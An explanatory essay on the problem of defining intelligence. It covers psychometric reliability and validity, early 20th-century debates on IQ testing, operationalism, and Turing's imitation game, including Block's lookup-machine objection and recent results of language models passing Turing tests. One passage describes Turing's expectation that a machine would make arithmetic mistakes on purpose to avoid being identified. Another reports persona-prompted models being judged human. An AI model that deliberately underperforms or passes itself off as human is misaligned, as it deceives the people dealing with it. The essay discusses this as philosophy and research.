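# Measuring Intelligence Without a Clear Definition

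## What is a test of intelligence supposed to measure?

An intelligence test is a standard set of mental tasks, scored to compare each person with others of the same age. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon built the first modern test in Paris in 1905 to find children who would struggle in ordinary classes. Psychologists have since tested millions of schoolchildren, soldiers and job applicants, but they still do not agree on what intelligence is.

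A twelve-year-old girl spends half an hour with a psychologist. She explains what twenty words mean, repeats ten strings of digits and completes ten patterns that have a piece missing. She gets 31 of the 40 right. The psychologist compares this with the results of other twelve-year-olds and gives her a score of 110, somewhat above the average of 100. The score is at least a record of how she did on forty questions one morning. But her school wants to use it to predict how she will cope with harder work, and the psychologist would like to use it to say something about her mind.

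### What a score can show

Psychologists call intelligence a construct. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes a construct as something nobody observes directly, which researchers infer from patterns in what people think and do. Anxiety and self-esteem are also constructs, and Gignac and Szodorai count energy in physics as one too. The girl's score of 110 is a proxy, something observable that stands in for the construct. A psychologist can check how good the proxy is by comparing it with a criterion, an outside standard such as school marks.

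The usual comparison is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Squaring it gives the share of variance (the average squared distance from the mean) that the two sets have in common. If test scores and marks correlate at 0.60, they share 36 percent of their variance (0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36), not 60 percent. A school that predicted every pupil's marks from the test by the best straight line would still leave 64 percent of the variance in marks unexplained. Its typical error would be only a fifth smaller than if it had guessed the average mark for everyone, because the square root of 0.64 is 0.8.

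Then there is luck. The girl may have slept badly, or guessed a word right. Test theory deals with this in one line:

observed score = true score + error

The girl's "true score" is only the average she would get if she could take the test repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. Error is whatever pushes a single result above or below that average. Reliability, the consistency of a test's scores when nothing has changed in the person, is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores. Testers can estimate it by giving the same children two equivalent versions and correlating the results. Suppose the reliability is 0.90 and the scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, the square root of the variance) of 15 points. The total variance is then 225. Error accounts for a tenth of that, or 22.5, so its standard deviation is about 4.7 points. The girl's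 score of 110 is therefore consistent with a true score from roughly 101 to 119.

A true score need not be a score for intelligence. Suppose a school nurse measured the distance around each pupil's head and the school called the result an intelligence score. Repeated measurements of the same pupil would give nearly the same number, so reliability would be close to 1, but each pupil's true score would be for head size. Gignac and Szodorai note in a footnote that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, which concerns whether one can justifiably read a score as a sign of a particular attribute.

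The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell, following Francis Galton in England, tested how finely people could tell sensations apart. By 1901 Cattell and his students had found no relationship between those tests and academic grades, and psychologists generally abandoned the approach, according to an introduction to Binet and Simon's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of Intellectual Level of Subnormals*. The result is not conclusive on its own, because measurement error pulls correlations toward zero. A missing correlation counts against a test only when both measures are reliable enough to have shown one. For example, if two attributes correlate at 0.50 and the measures of them have reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.81, the observed correlation will be 0.50 × √(0.49 × 0.81), or about 0.32.

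A test that is useful for one purpose is not necessarily useful for another. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a 1921 symposium of psychologists, Thurstone insisted that nobody should call a test good without saying what it is good for. He warned against assuming that a new test predicts a criterion because it correlates well with the Army Alpha, the group test that the US Army gave recruits in the First World War, and the Army Alpha predicts that criterion. If the new test correlates 0.70 with the Army Alpha, and the Army Alpha correlates 0.60 with the criterion, the correlation between the new test and the criterion can lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99, since each may overlap with a different part of what the Army Alpha measures.

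Thurstone thought that a criterion is easy to find for practical jobs like selecting clerks, but that there is probably none for what he called pure intelligence, and he was not sure that anyone had ever measured it. Psychologists later developed construct validity to deal with the lack of a criterion. Construct validity is how well evidence and theory together support the claim that a test measures a given construct.

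### Ranking people and measuring them

On the usual scale, an IQ of 110 puts the girl ahead of about three-quarters of children her age. This is an ordinal statement, meaning that it concerns only order. An interval scale also has equal units. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise in temperature as going from 20 to 30. IQ points may not be equal units in this sense. Test makers convert raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, but this conversion does not ensure that the step from 85 to 100 represents the same difference in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

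Many uses of an intelligence test require only the order of the scores, such as picking the top tenth of a school's pupils. Other claims also depend on the size of the gaps between scores. *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a statement signed by 52 professors, put the average difference between members of the same family at about 12 IQ points. Averaging such gaps treats the distance from 80 to 92 as equal to the distance from 118 to 130. If one pair of brothers scores 80 and 92, and another pair scores 118 and 128, the first pair differs more. But stretching the top of the scale could turn the 128 into 134 without changing anyone's rank, and then the second pair would differ more. If the test captures only order, there is no fact about which pair is further apart.

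Children's scores in Thurstone's day were given as a "mental age", the age at which the average child does equally well. Thurstone was uneasy about this unit. He suggested giving an eight-year-old's percentile rank among other eight-year-olds, which shows only how the children are ordered, or the distance from their average in standard deviations. Standard deviations are equal units of test score, but they may not be equal units of ability.

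### Four things a definition can be

People ask for at least four different things when they ask for a definition of intelligence, so the complaint that nobody can define it is less precise than it sounds.

One kind of definition describes ordinary usage, as a dictionary does. Psychologists have never had to follow ordinary usage, and this has caused trouble. In the magazine article *Can Intelligence Be Measured?*, McCullough (1922) argued that the average man took intelligence to mean much the same as knowledge, as in the army's intelligence service, and so could make little sense of reports about mental tests. McCullough wanted psychologists to pick another word.

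A definition can also name a measuring procedure. Philosophers call this an operational definition, and the psychologist Edwin Boring gave a blunt example in 1923 when he wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Terman (1921) had warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale, even though he had made the best-known American scale.

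A theory of a thing's nature tries to explain why the thing behaves as it does. Chemistry, for example, describes the water molecule and uses that description to explain why water boils and freezes as it does. Thurstone attempted such a theory of intelligence, which he described as the capacity to hold back an instinctive response while it is still forming and to reshape it by imagining what else one might do. Few of his colleagues took up the theory, and more than seventy years later Gottfredson's statement described the brain processes behind intelligence as "still little understood".

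Finally, one can point to clear examples. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thorndike estimated that people sorting human behavior into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in about 90 percent of cases, but would rarely agree if they had to make the division absolute. He wrote that hoeing corn and shooting a rabbit are easy to distinguish from studying botany and ballistics, but that there are many intermediate forms.

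People roughly agree on how to use the word "intelligence" and on many examples of it, and they have many procedures for measuring it, but they have no agreed theory of what it is. This matters most when two respectable tests rank the same children differently. The ordinary meaning of the word is too vague to settle which test is wrong, the agreed examples are little help in ranking children in the middle of the range, and each test provides only its own ranking.

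### A century of definitions

The reference publisher EBSCO counts fourteen investigators whose views appeared in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*'s 1921 symposium. Colvin, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, equated intelligence with the capacity to learn. Rudolf Pintner wrote of adapting to relatively new situations, Terman of abstract thinking, and Thorndike of "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact".

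These answers affect which questions belong in a test. The girl, for example, had to explain twenty words. Colvin observed that vocabulary questions require little ingenuity, so they suit an intelligence test only if one assumes that what children have already learned shows how well they can learn. That requires them all to have had the same opportunity to learn the words. Someone who held strictly to Pintner's view would have less reason to ask about familiar words at all. Thurstone doubted that timed tests were fair to people who think slowly and deeply.

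Thorndike wanted psychologists to claim only that intelligence tests predict how people will handle other tasks, some more accurately than others. He imagined a twelve-year-old boy who had taken several of the tests then in use, twice each. The boy's score would predict rather accurately how he would handle book learning, less accurately how he would think about a machine he tended or crops he grew, and perhaps less accurately still how he would deal with people.

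According to Gignac and Szodorai, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman repeated the exercise in 1986 with two dozen experts and got two dozen definitions. The experts disagreed less than that count suggests. Sternberg and Kaufman compared the two rounds in *Human Abilities* and found that learning and adaptation were prominent in both. The later group added metacognition, people's understanding and control of their own thinking.

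Gottfredson's statement is the nearest thing to a vote. It appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* during the public controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray on intelligence and class in America. It describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. The signatories included John Carroll, Raymond Cattell, Hans Eysenck, Arthur Jensen, Paul Meehl and Robert Plomin, all major figures in the study of mental differences. Gottfredson had invited 131 academics to sign, given them less than a week and allowed no changes to the text. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined. Seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, eleven did not know enough to say, and thirty had other reasons, ranging from its tone to fear for their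 positions. Only four rejected its conception of intelligence outright. This is decent evidence of broad acceptance, but weaker evidence about the definition in particular, because signers were also endorsing claims about heredity and about racial differences in average scores.

Gignac and Szodorai find the definition unsatisfying because it lists examples of mental abilities without identifying what unites them. They instead define intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal using perceptual and cognitive processes. The word "maximal" distinguishes what people can do from what they usually do. The two correlate at only about 0.45, so they share about 20 percent of their variance.

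*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) is the largest such collection, with 18 definitions from reference works and organizations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from researchers in artificial intelligence. Legg and Hutter, both computer scientists, thought that many of these expressed the same idea in different words, and identified three common features: intelligence belongs to an agent dealing with an environment, it involves success at some goal, and it depends on adapting to different goals and environments. Their own definition combines these features as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

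The entries in the collection overlap, but some disagree in substance and not just in wording. Cyril Burt wanted to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry, while Thurstone made the will to carry a thought into action a component of everyday intelligence. They would therefore judge a child who does well through sheer persistence differently. Anne Anastasi called intelligence a composite of the several functions that a particular culture requires for getting ahead. Jensen considered it a single general factor in every kind of performance, close to what psychologists call g.

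Some researchers are less troubled than outsiders by the lack of a clear definition. *Can We Define Intelligence* (Cambridge University Press, 2016) argues that researchers have agreed enough to make progress for over a hundred years, and that the definition evolves with the findings, as it does in every science. A survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), partly supports this view. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers, mostly in neuroscience and fields close to artificial intelligence. When offered ten criteria of intelligence, 86 percent chose generalization, 83 percent adaptability and 83 percent reasoning, with little variation by field or seniority.

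People agree more easily when they tick boxes than when they write their own definitions. Two of the three most popular choices were also similar, since the questionnaire explained adaptability partly as handling novel tasks and generalization as handling new types of data and situations. Many other people quit after the opening questions about themselves, before reaching any about intelligence. The consensus did not extend to measurement: 62 percent of respondents thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. Tests of generalization had the most support, at 37 percent, and respondents generally rejected the other options, including IQ tests.

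## Can intelligence be defined as whatever the tests test?

Most of the researchers in that survey thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately. To judge the tests this way, they needed some idea of intelligence that did not come from the tests. Someone who defines intelligence operationally gives up any such idea and takes intelligence to be whatever the tests test, so describing the test is enough to say what intelligence is. Philosophers call the general view operationalism, and its best-known statement comes from a physicist.

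### Length by rods and by light

Percy Bridgman studied matter under very high pressure at Harvard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures at which every known gauge broke down, and he had to find new ways to measure pressure each time he broke his own record. This gave him a practical reason to ask what a number means once the old instrument has stopped working. Einstein gave him another reason by asking how anyone would find out whether two distant events happen at the same time. Physicists had assumed the answer was the same for every observer, but Einstein showed that it depends on how the observer is moving. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) concluded that any concept means "nothing more than a set of operations".

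Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, one lays a rod end over end and counts how many times it fits. For a large tract of land, surveyors measure one base line with a tape, then sight on distant points and work out the other distances from the angles. They have to assume that light travels in straight lines and that light beams obey Euclid's geometry. Bridgman held that the two procedures give two concepts, "tactual" and "optical" length, which strictly ought to have separate names. Physicists could keep one name for convenience, because nobody had detected a difference between the results where both procedures were possible. He warned that more precise instruments might one day reveal a difference.

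In another of his cases, the results do differ. To measure a moving streetcar, a person can climb aboard with a meter stick, or observers on the street can mark where its two ends are at the same moment and measure the distance between the marks. At ordinary speeds the answers match. If the streetcar traveled at 60 percent of the speed of light, a passenger would find it 10 meters long and the observers would find it 8. Both would be right, because on Bridgman's view they would have measured different things that share a name.

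### Lippmann's complaint and Boring's slogan

Boring's slogan about intelligence appeared four years before Bridgman's book, during a public argument over the army tests. The journalist Walter Lippmann was the testers' best-known critic.

Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, compared an intelligence test with a pair of scales. When we weigh a child, we know that we are measuring how many standard pounds it takes to balance the earth's pull on the child's body. The intelligence tester has no such standard. He guesses which mental abilities matter in life, invents puzzles that he hopes will call on them, and keeps the ones that about 60 percent of children of a given age can solve. The Stanford-Binet, Terman's American version of Binet's test, asked twelve-year-olds to define three of five words, one of which was "justice". Saying that it is what you get when you go to court counted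 as correct, but "to be honest" did not. Lippmann thought that such puzzles might test intelligence, some aspect of it, or neither, and that nobody knew which.

A week later, in *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests*, Lippmann (1922) imagined a committee of sports experts who have an hour to test everyone's athletic ability. They settle on sprinting, jumping, throwing a ball at a target, hitting a punching machine, tackling a dummy and playing a little golf. Champions mostly do better than poor athletes. Lippmann granted that the results might give some clue to athletic ability, but the committee would still have to show that high scorers succeed at actual sports. He also dismissed Terman's observation that IQs closely follow a bell curve. If testers flipped a coin several times for each child and counted the heads, he pointed out, they would get an even better curve.

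Boring's *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* came out in 1923 in the same magazine, the *New Republic*. Boring added a note that he had written it before Lippmann's "latest series" appeared, although it is easy to read as a reply. He did not identify the series, so the note leaves open whether he had read the articles of November 1922.

Boring first reported that people differ greatly in their scores, that a second attempt changes those scores little, and that a different test puts people in roughly the same order. He also found that children improve until about fourteen and tend to keep their rank as they do. He then proposed that "at the start" intelligence should mean no more than being good at intelligence tests. He admitted that the definition was narrow and wished that psychologists had chosen a more technical word. He also meant his proposal to hold only "until further scientific observation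 allows us to extend the definition", a condition that people leave out when they quote the slogan alone.

Boring used this narrow meaning to calm public alarm over newspaper reports that the average American had a mental age of fourteen. He answered that only tested intelligence stops growing at that age, while skill and knowledge presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored low on the tests, but nobody doubted the surgeons' value to the army.

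Boring was less careful about how observation would extend the definition, which he proposed to do through correlation. If some capacity correlates with intelligence at 60 percent, he wrote, we may think of it as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent some special ability. But at that correlation, intelligence accounts for only 36 percent of the variance among people in that capacity, the square of 0.60. Some of the remainder is measurement error rather than special ability. For intelligence to account for 60 percent of the variance, the correlation would have to be about 0.77.

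Boring also noticed that the parts of a test, such as arithmetic and verbal relations, generally correlate less with one another than whole tests do. He supposed that each part draws on a "common factor", which is intelligence, and on a special ability, and that the special abilities cancel out in the total. (Short tests are also less reliable than long ones, which would lower the correlations among the parts even without special abilities.) He concluded that there is no test of pure intelligence. A strict operationalist could not say this, since a test that defines intelligence measures nothing else. A few paragraphs earlier, Boring had treated intelligence as a score, but here he used it to help explain the score.

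Verhaegh, in *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, calls Boring's early position "proto-operationism". Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, sees elements of the later doctrine in it but insists that it differs significantly from Bridgman's view. Green seems right to distinguish the two, since Boring defined intelligence by the tests so that he could then investigate it, whereas Bridgman's formula equates a concept with the procedure for measuring it.

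### Could the test be wrong?

If a test defines intelligence, there is no point in asking whether it measures intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with emphasizing in 1972 that a method is automatically valid if it supplies the whole meaning of a concept. A school nurse who called head measurements intelligence scores would then be as right as a psychologist who used an intelligence test.

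Under the strict view, testing can still fail in some ways. A tester can depart from the procedure, say by using a misprinted answer key. A test can give inconsistent scores, or its scores can be useless for predicting anything else. But suppose someone counts the books in each child's home and calls the total an intelligence score. The count would be consistent, and it might predict school marks fairly well. A strict operationalist would have no grounds for calling it a bad test of intelligence. Anyone who reads Alan Turing's conversation test for machines as an operational definition faces the same difficulty.

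Uljana Feest, a philosopher who has studied the early operationists in psychology, has a better reply. She argues that most of them never held the strict view. In a 2005 paper that the encyclopedia quotes, she says they were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage" of a concept by naming the results they would treat as signs of what they were studying. Edward Tolman, for example, defined hunger in rats by the time since their last feeding. He did not deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed a way to control it in his experiments. If a sick rat refused food after a day without any, Tolman could have said that his definition had failed for that rat.

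Feest (2010), in *Concepts as Tools in the Experimental Generation of Knowledge in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, proposes that concepts are research tools, which scientists need most when they know little about what they are studying. She gave an example in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Researchers found that people could do poorly on ordinary tests of recall and recognition and still do well on priming tests, which detect whether an earlier encounter with something affects a later response to it. They inferred a distinct kind of memory, implicit memory, and used priming tests to study it long before they had a clear concept of it. Feest thinks such work can eventually produce different ways of measuring the same thing.

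Boring's "at the start" and "until" fit this reading well. But the reading gives up what made the slogan attractive, which was that it settled Lippmann's question by definition. If the test is only a provisional sign of intelligence, he can ask again whether it is a good one.

### Two tests, two intelligences

Boring reported that before the war, psychologists had put the average adult mental age at about sixteen. He wrote that the army results "correct the earlier finding". But if the army's tests and the earlier ones each defined a different intelligence, the army results could not correct the earlier finding, just as a new figure for average weight could not correct an old one for average height.

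Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, thought that multiplying concepts in Bridgman's way would break science into endless separate concepts of length, temperature and everything else, when the aim was a simple and unified account. Green takes an earlier and more damaging objection from a 1928 review by L. J. Russell. If a ruler and a surveyor's triangulation measure two different things, then getting the same number from both means nothing. It would be like a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across his chest both happening to read 37.

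Bridgman's best answer is that we have to show that two procedures measure the same thing before we treat them as one. The rod and the surveyor's instrument can share a name because their results agree within the error of measurement, but intelligence tests agree much less closely. Lippmann cited a correlation of 0.80 between the Army Alpha and the Army Beta, the version for recruits who could not read English. If the girl who scored 110 takes a second test that correlates with her first at 0.80, the best prediction of her new score is 108, and about 95 percent of children with her first score would get between 90 and 126. Luck accounts for much of this spread, since even an equivalent version of the first test, with a reliability of 0.90, would leave a range from 96 to 122. The rest suggests that the two tests measure partly different things, unless the second is less reliable. A school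 that changes tests would do well to record which one each child took.

Keeping the concepts apart does not explain why the tests agree as much as they do. Boring attributed the agreement to a common factor. Lippmann accepted that the tests measured roughly the same capacities, but he noted that they all came from a common source and thought they might especially favor people who are good at Sunday newspaper puzzles. Van der Maas and colleagues have since defended Boring's slogan without relying on a common factor.

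### Better and worse tests

Psychologists believe that they improve their tests when they revise them. But if a test defines intelligence, a psychologist who replaces a bad question is now measuring something different. Green finds the same problem in Bridgman, who spoke of better and worse operations. Most people would say that an electronic watch measures time better than a spring-driven one. Green argues that this has no meaning unless time exists apart from the watches.

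The example is less decisive than it looks. After a month, ten electronic watches set to the same time will still nearly agree, while ten spring-driven ones probably will not. That is a reason to prefer the electronic watches, even if we have not defined time. Similarly, a psychologist can call a revised test better because its scores are more consistent or are related to more things outside the test. Bridgman himself distinguished concepts that physicists can measure only by the defining operation from those they can measure in several distinct ways, which he took as a sign of physical reality. He thought that the stress inside a solid body met this standard but that the electric field did not.

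This covers many ordinary revisions, but not all of them. Lippmann's committee might find that golf scores correlate poorly with scores in the other events, drop golf and add a second sprint. The total would probably become more consistent, but the test would be less fair to golfers. Objecting to the change requires an idea of athletic ability from outside the committee's test, and golf tournaments help to provide one. Thurstone doubted that any such outside criterion exists for pure intelligence.

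### What an operational definition is good for

Bridgman retreated from his formula. According to the encyclopedia, by 1938 he thought that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". In 1953 he told a symposium on operationalism that he had created a Frankenstein.

Stating the procedure is still worthwhile. Because Terman published his scoring rules, Lippmann could find out that a twelve-year-old got no credit for saying that justice is "to be honest", and another tester could ask the same question and mark it the same way. But neither could learn from the rules whether a child who gave that answer was less intelligent than one who mentioned going to court.

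## Does Turing's test measure intelligence or change the question?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, also replaced a disputed word with a procedure. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he began with the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define "think". He argued that if the word means whatever people ordinarily use it to mean, answering the question would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with one about a game, which he considered closely related and much less ambiguous.

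### The imitation game

In the first version of the game, an interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, to find out which is which. The woman tries to help the interrogator, while the man tries to cause a mistake. If asked about his hair, for example, he might reply that it is shingled and about nine inches long. They type their answers so that their voices don't reveal their sex. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would choose wrongly as often as before.

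Because the test is typed, the interrogator can ask about nearly any subject without seeing or hearing the witness. In Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness replies that he never could write poetry. The witness then takes 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is too low by 100. Turing expected a well-programmed machine to make such mistakes on purpose, since perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

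Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying them after five minutes. This forecast is the source of the claim, sometimes made, that a machine passes if it fools 30 percent of its judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes the forecast from the test itself, in which both the time limit and the success rate are adjustable. Turing's own standard was how well men do in the same game when they pretend to be women. If they fool the interrogator in 30 percent of games, a machine that does the same has matched them. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his 2004 introduction to Turing's paper, therefore treats the man's game as part of the scoring. Recent experimenters have skipped it and asked whether interrogators do better than a coin toss, which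 can be a much harder standard for the machine.

By either standard, the result differs in kind from the girl's score of 110. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block pointed out that "intelligent" in discussions of Turing's test means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. Even if the test works, it does not measure how much intelligence anything has.

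### What passing has to do with thinking

Turing called his original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Yet he admitted he could not abandon it altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new question was a suitable replacement. Anyone who wants to use the game to draw a conclusion about thinking needs a link between playing it well and thinking, and the possible links differ greatly in strength.

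Turing evidently did not intend the strongest reading of his test, which defines thinking as passing it. Under that definition, a machine that fails does not think, whatever the reason for its failure. Turing considered the objection that a machine might lose the game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play well. Copeland adds that in 1952 Turing expressly denied trying to define thinking.

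In 1990, the cognitive scientist Robert French illustrated the objection with imaginary islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. They test whether something can fly by checking whether they can tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Airplanes, helicopters and bats would all fail. French thought Turing's test was similarly a test for human intelligence. An interrogator could ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal, and people's answers would draw on a lifetime of half-noticed associations that a machine would lack. (Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they may have picked up more of these associations than French expected.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Turing never said everything intelligent can hold a conversation with us, only that a thing that can do so probably has intelligence like ours.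 French's example therefore refutes the definition of intelligence as passing the test, but not the weaker claim that passing is evidence of intelligence.

One of these is that passing is logically sufficient for thinking. That means nothing could possibly pass without thinking, though some thinkers may fail. A single imaginable machine that passes without a mind would refute this, even if nobody could ever build it.

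A more modest claim is that, given what else we know about the world, passing the test is enough to show that something thinks. Copeland compares passing to breathing, since anyone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but a person can be alive without doing so. On Copeland's reading, Turing needed to claim only that whatever passes in the actual world does think. Turing called passing a "criterion" for thinking, but he did not mean an outside standard like the school marks that testers use to check their tests.

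The weakest claim for Turing's test is that passing it is evidence that a machine thinks. We would still have to work out how much a pass raises that probability.

Turing defended his test by pointing to how we judge whether other people think. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would leave each of us certain only of our own thoughts. With other people, he said, we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also noted that examiners play a two-person version of the game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learned it "parrot fashion".

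The comparison with the examiner supports less than it seems to. The examiner already knows that the student is a human who learned to talk in the ordinary way, and only wants to know whether he understands the subject. With a machine, we would be using the same conversation to establish that anyone is there to understand the subject.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot takes Turing to hold that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how judges respond to it, much as whether something is red depends partly on how it looks to people with normal sight. In a 1948 report, Turing had written that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Proudfoot's reading would explain why he put a human judge in the test. But if people got better at spotting a chatbot's habits, the chatbot could then stop being intelligent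 without changing in any way. And while we can say fairly well who has normal sight and what counts as good light, it is much less clear who the normal interrogator would be.

### Block's machine

Block set out to refute the claim that a capacity for good conversation is enough for intelligence. He repeatedly strengthened his opponents' position before attacking it.

He began with the operational reading, which says that a machine is intelligent if it passes. This makes the test infallible, as Boring's slogan does when taken strictly. One way to fix this is to identify intelligence with a disposition to pass. A lucky pass is then weak evidence of intelligence, and an intelligent machine can sometimes fail.

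The judges are still a problem because they may reject an intelligent machine whose style seems mechanical, or accept a stupid one. ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program picked out "father", which ranked above "everybody", and asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. When it found no key word, it could return to an earlier remark or use a stock reply. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block thought it silly to let the question of whether a machine thinks depend on how gullible people are.

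So Block removed the judges from the definition. If we could specify what makes a reply sensible without relying on anyone's opinion about who is intelligent, then intelligence would be the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator might say. He wrote "capacity" because an intelligent being might be paralyzed or might prefer to act stupid. He doubted that anyone could define "sensible" this way but assumed it was possible for the sake of argument.

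Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a very long list of conversations. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. The programmers write out every one in which the second speaker's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the interrogator responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since it only looks up replies that its programmers thought of, including any clever puns.

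Block compared this with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man seems to be a genius until we find out how he does it. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what goes on inside the system that produces it.

Block admitted that he could not say much about what intelligence is. But he argued that if someone offered a definition of life that made paper clips alive, we could reject it without having a better one. He is right, and in the same way we can sometimes show that a mental test is bad before anyone has defined intelligence. This method works only where we are surer of the example than of the definition. Almost everyone is sure that paper clips aren't alive, and most people are fairly sure that the lookup machine isn't intelligent. The method is much less useful for a system that people disagree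 about.

### Does the size of the list matter?

Block supposed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful sentences of 20 words, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He pointed out that a branching list would be much shorter, because the programmers need only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types 50 of the 100 sentences, the list has about 10<sup>750</sup> branches. At the same pace, the interrogator would make about four remarks in five minutes. Even that would require 10<sup>60</sup> stored replies, and the Earth contains only about 10<sup>50</sup> atoms.

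Block did not think this mattered, because he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and such a claim has to hold for every logically possible machine. Copeland agrees that a definition would have to meet this standard, but he denies that Turing offered one. If Turing claimed only that anything that passes the test in the actual world thinks, a machine that nobody could build is not a counterexample. Copeland also notes that Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published the lookup objection in 1956, long before Block.

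Copeland seems right about Turing. But the size of the list shows only that a machine that passes a real test must do something other than look up whole conversations. There may be other ways to pass without thinking. Block suggested one, which combines a smaller list with tricks like ELIZA's.

Another reply is to change the definition. Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block answered that this concedes his main point, because it makes intelligence depend on how the machine produces its replies.

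The computer scientist Drew McDermott questioned in 2014 whether the lookup machine is so obviously stupid. He argued that we should not imagine people composing all the replies. The list might instead come from a working computer model of a human mind, which another program had automatically converted into a table to make it run faster. If we credited the model with thoughts, he said, we could not just dismiss the idea that the table has them too. A defender of Block could reply that the thinking happened while the computer was working out the entries, and that the table only stores the results. It is hard to know how much to trust anyone's intuitions about a machine of this size.

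### What a pass is worth

The evidential reading survives Block's argument, and we can illustrate it with numbers. Suppose we have 1,000 machines and think, before testing them, that 100 are intelligent, so the prior probability that any one of them is intelligent is 0.10. If an intelligent machine has a 70 percent chance of passing, we would expect 70 of the 100 to pass.

If 5 percent of the 900 unintelligent machines pass as well, that adds another 45. Of the 115 machines that pass, 70 are intelligent, so a pass raises the probability from 0.10 to about 0.61. If half of the unintelligent machines pass, that adds 450, and only 70 of the 520 that pass are intelligent. The probability rises to just 0.13. In general, if *f* is the share of unintelligent machines that pass, Bayes' rule gives:

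P(intelligent, given a pass) = (0.10 × 0.70) / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × *f*)

When *f* reaches 0.70, a pass tells us nothing, because both kinds of machine pass equally often.

To estimate *f*, we would have to collect machines that we know to be unintelligent and count how many pass. ELIZA could be one of them, but interrogators usually catch it, and we most need the rate for machines that are good enough to leave us in doubt. To decide which of those are unintelligent, we need an independent way of recognizing intelligence, and if we had a good one, we would have less use for Turing's test.

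Block's argument is a reason to look inside the machine. This is easy with ELIZA, which he described as two hundred lines of BASIC. But Turing deliberately allowed machines into his test whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and language models are close to this.

### Language models play the game

Programs did badly at the imitation game for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that, at the end of the twentieth century, judges could still easily tell that every entrant in the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, was a program.

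Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, tried a two-party version. Participants talked for five minutes with either a person or a machine and then said which they thought it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time, ELIZA 22 percent, and actual people only 67 percent.

The same researchers then ran Turing's three-party game and reported the results in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Nearly 500 people took part, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Some were undergraduates and others were paid participants recruited online. Each interrogator chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for five minutes, then judged which was human. The researchers gave some of the models a "persona" prompt, which told the model to adopt a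 particular human character and writing style.

| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona prompt | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona prompt | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without it | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without it | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

In a separate replication with 15-minute conversations, suitably prompted models could still pass as human.

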